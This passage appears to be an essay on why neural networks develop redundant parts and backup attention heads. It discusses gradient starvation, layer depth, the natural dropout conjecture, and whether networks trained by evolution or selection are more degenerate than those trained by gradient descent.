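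Chen and colleagues found large clusters of nearly identical neurons in two standard image classifiers. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, usually left fewer distinct neurons. The effect was strong in one layer that had twice as many channels as the layer before it, as if some of the extra capacity had gone unused. They didn't test transformers, although they expect much of the theory to apply. Neurons with residual connections have to meet stricter conditions.

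Stochastic collapse can turn two separate neurons into near-copies without either one being copied. This weakens one of the predictions about selection, because near-copies need not come from a Darwinian process in which parts multiply as genes do.

### When one part does all the work

Other features of gradient descent work against overlap. Suppose path b receives an input a third as strong as path a's, so the output is a + b/3. The slope for b is a third as steep, and each increase in b adds a third as much to the output, so b's contribution grows one ninth as fast as a's. If both weights start at zero, path a ends up contributing 0.9 and path b 0.1.

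If path a had been missing from the start, path b would have kept growing until its contribution reached 1 and it fit the target alone. But path a removed most of the error first, which left little to drive b's growth. Removing a from the finished network therefore leaves a squared error of 0.81.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and showed that common features can starve rare ones. The effect is particularly clear when a network chooses between two answers and is trained with the same kind of loss as a language model. When the answers are tied, the slope of the loss with respect to the right answer's logit has magnitude 0.5. Once the right answer leads by 5 logits, the slope is about 75 times smaller. The example still trains the network a little, but hardly enough to build a second way of getting the answer.

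*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points from two classes on a plane. When the classes curved around each other, a network with 500 hidden units used both horizontal and vertical position to separate them. After a slight shift in the points made horizontal position alone just enough to separate the classes, the network used only horizontal position. Longer training, weight decay and dropout didn't change this. Dropout probably failed because many units used horizontal position, so enough of them remained whenever it switched some off.

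The study also proved that strengthening one feature can reduce what a network learns about a weaker one. The proof assumes an extremely wide network, two classes and two features that interact during training, but the same tendency appeared in experiments with more realistic networks. Penalizing large logits instead of large weights made the network learn both features, because it couldn't keep lowering its loss by making more confident predictions from the stronger one.

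If attention heads compete in this way, it should be hard for a head to learn a job that other heads already do well. Backup heads would then have to learn the job before or at the same time as the main heads, or acquire the ability through some other job.

### Layers with little to do

Some parts are dispensable because training left them contributing very little. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, found that deep layers are less effective than expected in Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models. They attribute this to Pre-Layer Normalization, the usual arrangement, in which normalization rescales each layer's input but not the residual stream.

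*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows with a simple calculation that if each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the stream has a length of about √L after L layers. After 64 layers its length is about 8, so the next layer would need to write a vector eight times as long as the others to have a similar influence. Deep layers do write larger outputs, but apparently not large enough, and many of them barely change the stream.

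Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, tested this in models that differed only in depth. They replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation, and counted the layer as effective if the replacement raised the loss by more than 10%.

| Layers | Effective layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 13 | 13.65 |
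| 24 | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 18 | 13.47 |

Adding twenty layers increased the number of effective layers by only six and improved the model slightly. An ineffective layer could still perform a useful linear computation, so the number of ineffective layers doesn't measure how many layers could be removed together without harming the model.

It is less certain that normalization is the main cause. Sun and colleagues proposed dividing each layer's normalized input by the square root of the layer's number, which limits the growth of the stream. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this change did not discernibly increase the use of later layers. Models that gained layers during training did use their depth more, so the course of training seems to matter too. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models with up to 512 layers and found that Sun and colleagues' change made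 them worse beyond 96 layers, while models with the ordinary arrangement kept improving up to 256.

A weak layer is neither redundant nor degenerate, because no other part has to be able to do its job. Its weakness can explain why a model still works after the layer is removed, but not why later heads respond to the removal.

### A backup that reads the first path

Self-repair requires a later part to read an earlier part's output, either directly or through other parts. McGrath and colleagues show this with a toy model in which an early part writes x and a later part adds f(x, u), where u is the normal value of x. If f is always −x, the later part erases the earlier one's output. If f is 0 when x equals u and is u otherwise, the later part restores the output when an ablation sets x to 0. Both versions of f depend on x, since otherwise the later part would contribute the same amount with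 or without it.

The two-path network can include such a part. Suppose path b now supplies a fraction b of whatever path a has left undone, so the output is

a + b(1 − a)

The squared error is (1 − a)²(1 − b)². If a starts at 0.3 and b at 0.2, gradient descent with small steps takes a to 1 and b to about 0.61. (Very small steps leave the difference between (1 − a)² and (1 − b)² unchanged. The difference starts at −0.15, so when a reaches 1, (1 − b)² must be 0.15.)

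Path b contributes nothing in the finished network because path a does the whole job. If we remove a, however, b contributes 0.61, a self-repair of 61%. Nothing damaged the network during training or selected among variants. Path b acquired this ability while a was still learning. Once a could do the whole job, training no longer used b's ability, but nothing in training favored removing it.

This example assumes that the second path can already detect how much of the task remains. A transformer would have to learn to do this, though the iterative inference hypothesis suggests that some heads do. Weight decay would also gradually shrink an unused path, much as mutations disable spare genes. Backups should therefore last longer if they have another use or still contribute a little in the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small do contribute in the intact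 model.

### The natural dropout conjecture

McGrath and colleagues speculate that gradient descent occasionally breaks parts of a network. If so, training includes a kind of "natural dropout", and a network that can tolerate broken parts will have a lower loss.

The two-path example suggests that this would work for some kinds of overlap but not others. When the two paths add up and each breaks on 1% of steps, the best weights rise only from 0.5 to about 0.5025, because the network is intact on nearly every step. Losing a path then produces a squared error of 0.2475 instead of 0.25.

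A backup that reads the first path can learn from much rarer damage. Suppose path a is at 1 but breaks on a fraction q of steps. Path b affects the output only on those steps, so the average error is q(1 − b)², which is lowest at b = 1 however small q is. Rarer damage only slows b's learning. With a step size of 0.1 and breakages on 1% of steps, the gap between b and 1 halves about every 350 steps, and a large model may train for more than 100,000 steps. Weight decay could cancel this progress if it were stronger than the occasional signal from breakages.

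The conjecture could therefore explain self-repair if parts do break during training. But a backup also formed in the previous example, where nothing broke, so finding backups in a model trained without dropout doesn't show that natural dropout occurred. McGrath and colleagues mention another possible explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

### Heads that change jobs

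Some heads lose their functions during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-weight model, one head began moving names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head helped continue sequences such as the days of the week, but lost this ability near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer gained it.

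The model's performance stayed fairly stable through these changes, and the model kept solving the name task by the same sequence of steps. In larger models, the group of components doing each task tended to change less.

These losses might be the breakages the conjecture requires, but they could also be handovers. A second head might learn the function first, leaving the original with so little gradient that it drifts to a different one. Self-repair could cause this turnover. In the example with a backup of 0.61, if path a fell to 0, the slope pushing it back up would be only 15% as steep as without the backup, so training would do little to restore it. Tigges and colleagues thought self-repair might help keep performance stable, but left this for future work.

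The order of events would help distinguish these explanations. But Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart for most of training, so a loss that looks sudden could have taken hundreds of steps. Researchers would need more frequent checkpoints to see whether the replacement started before the loss.

Some attention heads don't change function. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that most of the final set of induction heads was identifiable within about 1% of training in three models with about a billion weights each. But *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) concluded that some induction heads in Pythia models later become function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. If a head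 keeps some of its old ability after such a change, it could act as a backup for its former function, although these results don't show that any backup arose this way.

Heads that suppress copying seem to have a simpler history. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traced one such head in the finished Pythia-160M back through training. At step 2,000, when the model was doing worse than chance on the study's task, the head gave less than 1% of its attention to the word it would later suppress. By step 3,000, as the model recovered, that share had risen to 85%. Suppression therefore became strong while it was improving the intact model's answers, so it did not need damage to develop.

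### How to test for natural dropout

Training sometimes damages a model more broadly, which offers a rough test. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studied how Pythia models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. Most models learned the behaviour first and later concentrated it in fewer neurons. A few had setbacks during training, and at the same time the mechanism spread over more neurons again. One model had its setback early, and its mechanism became sparse again. Another relearned agreement, but training ended before its mechanism could become sparse again.

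Damage came with a more widely spread mechanism, which fits the conjecture, but these models may simply have been relearning the task in the usual order, in which the mechanism is spread out at first and concentrated later. The early recovery also suggests that the wider spread can be temporary, whereas lasting protection would have to persist after the damage ended.

Researchers could look for the effect in individual heads by running the same ablations at many checkpoints. If natural dropout creates backups, compensation for a head should increase after that head temporarily fails, and by more than it does for similar heads that never fail. The heads being compared would need to contribute equally to the task, because the model may compensate more for important heads whether or not they fail.

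An experiment that changes the amount of breakage would give stronger evidence. Researchers could start several training runs from the same checkpoint with the same data and learning rate, then briefly disable random heads in one run and, in another, restore a head's earlier weights whenever it suddenly lost its function. This would be better than lowering the learning rate, which would probably reduce breakages but would also weaken stochastic collapse, so a fall in redundancy could have either cause.

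If natural dropout is responsible, the first run, in which researchers damage the heads, should develop stronger backups than an untouched run, and the second, in which they keep repairing the heads, should develop weaker ones. The second comparison matters more, because artificial damage could create backups even if natural damage never does. If backups grew just as strong in the second run as in the untouched one, that would be strong evidence against the conjecture.

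## Do networks trained by selection come out more degenerate?

Edelman and Gally's argument implies that networks trained by selection should be more degenerate than networks trained by gradient descent. The most direct test would be to train the same network both ways and compare how well each version compensates for lost parts, but no published study appears to have done this. Researchers have instead compared how such networks tolerate noise in their weights, cope with lost neurons and organize a task internally. The results are mixed, and in one of the main comparisons the method closest to natural selection produced the most fragile networks.

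### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies train a network without backpropagation. In the common modern version, the training program makes a batch of altered copies by adding random noise to every weight, then scores each copy on the task. It moves the original weights towards the copies that scored well and away from those that scored badly, discards the copies, and starts again. If ε is the noise in a copy and Z is how far its score was above or below average, then

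change in weights = step size × average of (Z × ε)

This is selectionist in the weaker sense, because the variants exist before the test and the test only scores them. But the next network is a blend of all the variants, not a descendant of the best one.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) argued in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that an evolution strategy has a different objective from gradient descent. Gradient descent improves the score of one set of weights, while an evolution strategy improves the average score across all the copies.

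For example, suppose a weight has two good values. The score is 10 − 1,000x² at a distance x from the first and 9 − 10x² at a distance x from the second, so the first has the higher peak. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of x² is 0.01. The average scores are then 0 around the first value and 8.9 around the second, so the evolution strategy favors the second. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the averages are 9.9 and about 9, and it favors the first.

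So averaging over copies favors tolerance, provided that the noise is large enough and the program can't shrink it to fit a narrow peak. The preference can be strong. Lehman and colleagues tried the method on a landscape with a ring of high scores around a hole where the score was zero. With enough noise, the evolution strategy settled in the middle of the hole, because so many of the copies landed on the ring.

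They then trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid robot walk. They used an evolution strategy, a gradient-based method called TRPO, and a genetic algorithm that made each new generation from slightly mutated copies of the best 5% of about 12,500 networks. All three methods reached a score of about 6,000. They took ten networks from each method, made 1,000 noisy versions of each network, and ran each version 100 times. They measured robustness as the median score of the noisy versions divided by the score of the original.

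The evolution strategy's networks were significantly more robust than the others. But the gradient-trained networks were significantly more robust than the genetic algorithm's, even when the genetic algorithm's networks faced only the noise they had evolved with, about a ninth as large.

That result fits poorly with the selectionist prediction. Of the three methods, the genetic algorithm is the most like natural selection, since it copies and mutates whole networks, which then compete. Mutation puts some pressure on a population to be robust, as it does in organisms, but small mutations put on only a little, and larger ones destabilized training. The noise that the evolution strategy added during training, by contrast, was exactly the size used in the test. Damage during training seems to explain the tolerance better than selection does, as in the two-path example with dropout.

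*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) raises a further doubt about whether evolution strategies is special. It argues that, as the number of weights grows, the method becomes equivalent to finite differences, the textbook way of estimating a slope by nudging the weights and measuring how the score changes. Noise of 0.02 on each of 167,000 weights moves nearly every copy of a network a total distance close to 0.02 × √167,000, or about 8. If the argument is right, ordinary finite differences with nudges that large should produce equally robust networks.

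A network can tolerate noise without being degenerate. If its answer depends on a single path with a weight of 5, noise of 0.02 hardly affects the answer, but losing the path ruins it. Lehman and colleagues changed all the weights slightly and never removed a part.

### Networks that lose neurons

In *Influence of the learning method in the performance of feedforward neural networks*, Konomi and Sacha (2014) trained small classifiers, with 6 to 12 hidden neurons, on five standard datasets. For each dataset, they trained 20 networks by backpropagation and 20 by an evolutionary algorithm with a population of ten. They then switched off each hidden neuron in turn. The table shows the average percentage of cases the networks classified correctly.

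| Dataset | Backpropagation, intact | One neuron lost | Evolved, intact | One neuron lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 88.4 | 62.2 | 96.5 | 94.3 |
| Credit approval | 65.3 | 52.5 | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| Diabetes | 48.1 | 41.6 | 72.2 | 62.6 |
| Horse colic | 78.9 | 58.3 | 82.6 | 72.7 |
| Sonar | 82.5 | 70.5 | 94.6 | 86.9 |

Konomi and Sacha concluded that evolutionary training gives much more robust networks. When damaged, the evolved networks lost fewer points of accuracy than the backpropagation networks on four datasets, but more on the diabetes data. However, the backpropagation networks were worse on every dataset before any damage. On the diabetes data they were right only 48% of the time, when always giving the more common answer would have scored 65%. Something had gone wrong with their training, so the comparison partly reflects how well each set of networks was trained.

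The researchers also switched off every pair of hidden neurons. The usual sign of overlap is that losing two neurons does more than twice the damage of losing one. This happened in only one of ten cases, the evolved networks on the cancer data, which lost 2.3 points of accuracy with one neuron missing and 6.8 with two. The results show little sign that evolution produced backups, though accuracy is a crude measure of overlap because it can't fall far below guessing.

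Nor could these networks have shown self-repair, since with only one hidden layer the surviving neurons had no way to respond to the loss.

In *Evolution of Robust Developmental Neural Networks*, Hampton and Adami evolved rules for growing a network instead of evolving its weights, and the resulting networks could regrow and work again after severe damage. This recovery is more like a wound healing than a backup head taking over within a single calculation.

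### When evolution matches gradient descent

Some forms of selection can't produce networks distinguishable from those trained by gradient descent, because on average they change the weights in the same way. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a very simple kind of evolution. A program adds a small random number, with standard deviation σ, to each weight of a single network. If the loss does not rise, the program keeps the change. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is, and otherwise restores the old weights.

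Suppose a single weight can move up or down by 0.01, the slope of the loss is 2 and β is 1. The program always accepts a move down. A move up raises the loss by 0.02, so the program accepts it 98% of the time. The average move is therefore

½ × (−0.01) + ½ × 0.98 × 0.01 = −0.0001

which is a small step downhill. In general, when mutations are small, the average change in each weight is

−(βσ²/2) × slope

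which is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. Individual runs also wander randomly, so each one is gradient descent plus noise. If the program accepts only mutations that don't raise the loss, the average is still downhill, but the length of the step no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

Whitelam and colleagues compared evolutionary training with gradient descent on networks learning to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, averaging each weight over 100 evolutionary runs gave nearly the same values as gradient descent from the same starting weights.

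The match holds only for small mutations. In the example above, a mutation of size 1 gives an average move of −0.43, while the formula gives −1. The match also doesn't extend to methods that exchange weights between networks or evolve their wiring. Ordinary training isn't an exact match either, because its noise comes from random batches of data and, as stochastic collapse shows, can depend on the weights.

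But where evolution and noisy gradient descent produce the same weights equally often, no property of the finished network can be evidence of selection. Both methods also produce backup heads equally often, so finding one doesn't change the odds that the network was trained by selection.

The result also undermines Edelman and Gally's premise about credit assignment. Like the shared-reward rules Loewenstein studied, this program never computes which weight helped but still follows the gradient on average, so the lack of credit assignment at each step doesn't guarantee a different kind of network.

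Edelman and Gally could fairly reply that one network accepting tiny mutations is not what they meant by selection. Natural selection acts on populations, mixes genes from two parents and sometimes makes large changes. But this reply changes the claim to say that degeneracy comes from populations, mixing or large mutations, and not simply from keeping what works.

### Evolved pictures

The strongest evidence against the simple prediction comes from networks that draw pictures, which visitors bred on a website called Picbreeder. The site showed a visitor 15 images, the visitor picked one or more as parents, and the program mutated and combined the networks that drew them to make the next generation. The networks started small and gained neurons and connections over many generations.

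Each network produces only one image. It takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel gives the whole image. We can draw the activity of each hidden neuron the same way and see what every part of the network does.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took three Picbreeder networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and converted each into a standard layered network that does exactly the same calculation. They then gave each layered network new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce its picture. The pictures these retrained networks produced looked essentially identical to the originals.

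The networks were very different inside. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and the same neurons shaped both sides. Changing one weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the gradient-trained version, no layer before the output was symmetric, so the network seemed to build the two sides separately. Changing a weight usually distorted the picture in a way that made no sense for a skull.

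Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement "fractured" because the network splits what should be one concept into disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because those pieces interfere with unrelated ones. They describe the pieces as redundant because each is a different mechanism for the same function.

The evolved network had one mechanism where the network trained by gradient descent had two, which is roughly the opposite of what Edelman and Gally would lead us to expect.

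But duplicated mechanisms aren't necessarily backups. In the fractured skull, one mechanism handles pixels on the left and another handles pixels on the right, and nothing suggests that the right one would start drawing the left side if the left one failed. Kumar and colleagues changed weights one at a time and didn't test whether any part could replace another. Their finding is about whether a network reuses what it has learned, not whether it can still work after losing a part.

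Their evidence from language models has the same limitation. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. If GPT-3 did have separate mechanisms for adding different things, the one that worked evidently didn't compensate for the one that failed.

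### How fair was the comparison?

The two skull networks differed in much more than whether selection or gradient descent produced them. The evolved one came from a long line of networks that drew other pictures. Its ancestors became symmetric between about the 20th and 36th steps, then came to resemble a face, and only later a skull, so the skull inherited its symmetry. The other network was trained to reproduce the finished skull from the start. People also like symmetry, so visitors to the site may have favoured it directly.

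The architectures differed too. The evolved network grew from a small one, while gradient descent started with a full set of connections. When Kumar and colleagues tried gradient descent on the original sparse wiring, all three attempts got stuck. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) found that gradient descent can find well-organized solutions to this kind of problem, but only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity. So the wiring may account for part of the difference.

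A 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, which Kumar and colleagues describe, is a better control. Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm without the human visitors and gave it the fixed goal of reproducing particular Picbreeder images. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests fracture, though size alone doesn't prove it. Kumar and colleagues think aiming at a fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent, and I think the evidence favours their view.

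*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. When the researchers changed weights in one of the resulting skull networks, the picture changed fairly smoothly and usually still looked like a skull. The network was much less fractured than the gradient-trained one, but it had no neat controls for features such as the mouth or eyes. The researchers warn that the skulls were different and that this comparison, too, did not separate the effects of evolution from those of growing architectures.

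### Keeping some random weights and deleting the rest

A different kind of experiment tests whether an untrained network already contains a useful repertoire. The program selects which of the random weights to keep without changing their values, so anything the final network can do was already possible with some subset of the initial weights.

This is less surprising given how many combinations of connections there are. If a calculation requires a weight of 0.2 and the network has parallel connections with weights of −0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, keeping the first and last gives exactly 0.2. Ten connections give 1,023 combinations, and large networks have millions of connections.

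*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) showed that deleting the right weights from an untrained network could make it classify 86% of handwritten digits correctly, where guessing would get about 10%. Zhou and colleagues chose which weights to keep by first training the network normally. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2020) reported a subnetwork of random weights that matched the accuracy of a standard trained classifier on ImageNet.

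These results make the repertoire idea more plausible, but they don't show that ordinary training works this way. In their search, Ramanujan and colleagues gave each weight a score, kept the highest-scoring weights, and used backpropagation to adjust the scores. The variants existed before the search, as Edelman required, but the method still assigned credit to every weight. A system can therefore have both a repertoire and credit assignment, so one of Edelman and Gally's two arguments about degeneracy can apply without the other.

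In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky removed attention heads and MLPs from the trained language model BERT and looked for smaller subnetworks that could still learn a task. The best subnetworks did about as well as the full model, and even those built from the parts that had seemed least useful remained highly trainable.

So BERT has many workable starting points, and further training on a new task might select among them. But gradient descent created these starting points during the original training. The subnetworks also needed retraining before they could do the new task, whereas a backup head has to respond immediately, with the weights it already has.

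### Tuning language models by evolution

Until recently, evolution strategies seemed impractical for large language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to tune all the weights of models with up to 8 billion weights, with only 30 noisy copies of the model per step. On an arithmetic puzzle, they raised one 3-billion-weight model's score from 10% to 60.5%, while GRPO, a standard gradient-based reinforcement learning method, reached 32.5%. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) did not reproduce such a large advantage, and found the two methods within three or four points of each other.

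Qiu and colleagues expect models tuned this way to tolerate noise in their weights. They base this on the result of Lehman and colleagues, who used a network thousands of times smaller.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared how the two methods changed the weights of a 4-billion-weight model tuned on four tasks in turn. After the first task, both methods had similar accuracy, but the evolution strategy had moved the weights 87 times as far, in an almost unrelated direction. Even so, accuracy never dropped sharply when they blended the two sets of weights in various proportions.

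Most of that movement was drift. Nearly all directions in a model this large have little effect on the task, so nothing corrects the noise that builds up along them. For pure drift,

distance² = α² × T × d / N

where α is the step size, T the number of steps, d the number of weights and N the number of copies per step. With α = 0.00075, 100 steps, 4 billion weights and 30 copies, the formula predicts a distance of about 87, which is what Hoy and colleagues measured. The drift wasn't completely harmless, because accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while it rose slightly with GRPO.

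This is evidence of solution degeneracy, not of overlapping parts within either model. It also suggests that the model tolerated noise before the evolution strategy began tuning it, since the scores of the noisy copies could not have guided the tuning if those copies had been useless. The noise in each copy had a standard deviation of 0.0015 per weight, which put the copy a distance of about 95 from the original, farther than all the training on the first task moved the model.

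Tuning experiments also start from a model that already has backup heads from its training by gradient descent. A proper test of Edelman and Gally's prediction would have to train models from scratch. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) did this with a small language model that predicts text one character at a time, and found that training needed large populations. But that model is a recurrent network, so it lacks the attention heads in which researchers have studied backups.

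The missing experiment now looks feasible for a small transformer. Researchers could train three versions from scratch, one by gradient descent, one by an evolution strategy and one by a genetic algorithm, until all three did a task equally well. They could then remove the same kinds of parts from each and measure how much the later parts compensated. The experiment should also include a version trained by gradient descent with the evolution strategy's noise added to the weights at every step. If later parts compensated as much in that version as in the one trained by the evolution strategy, the noise would explain the result without selection.
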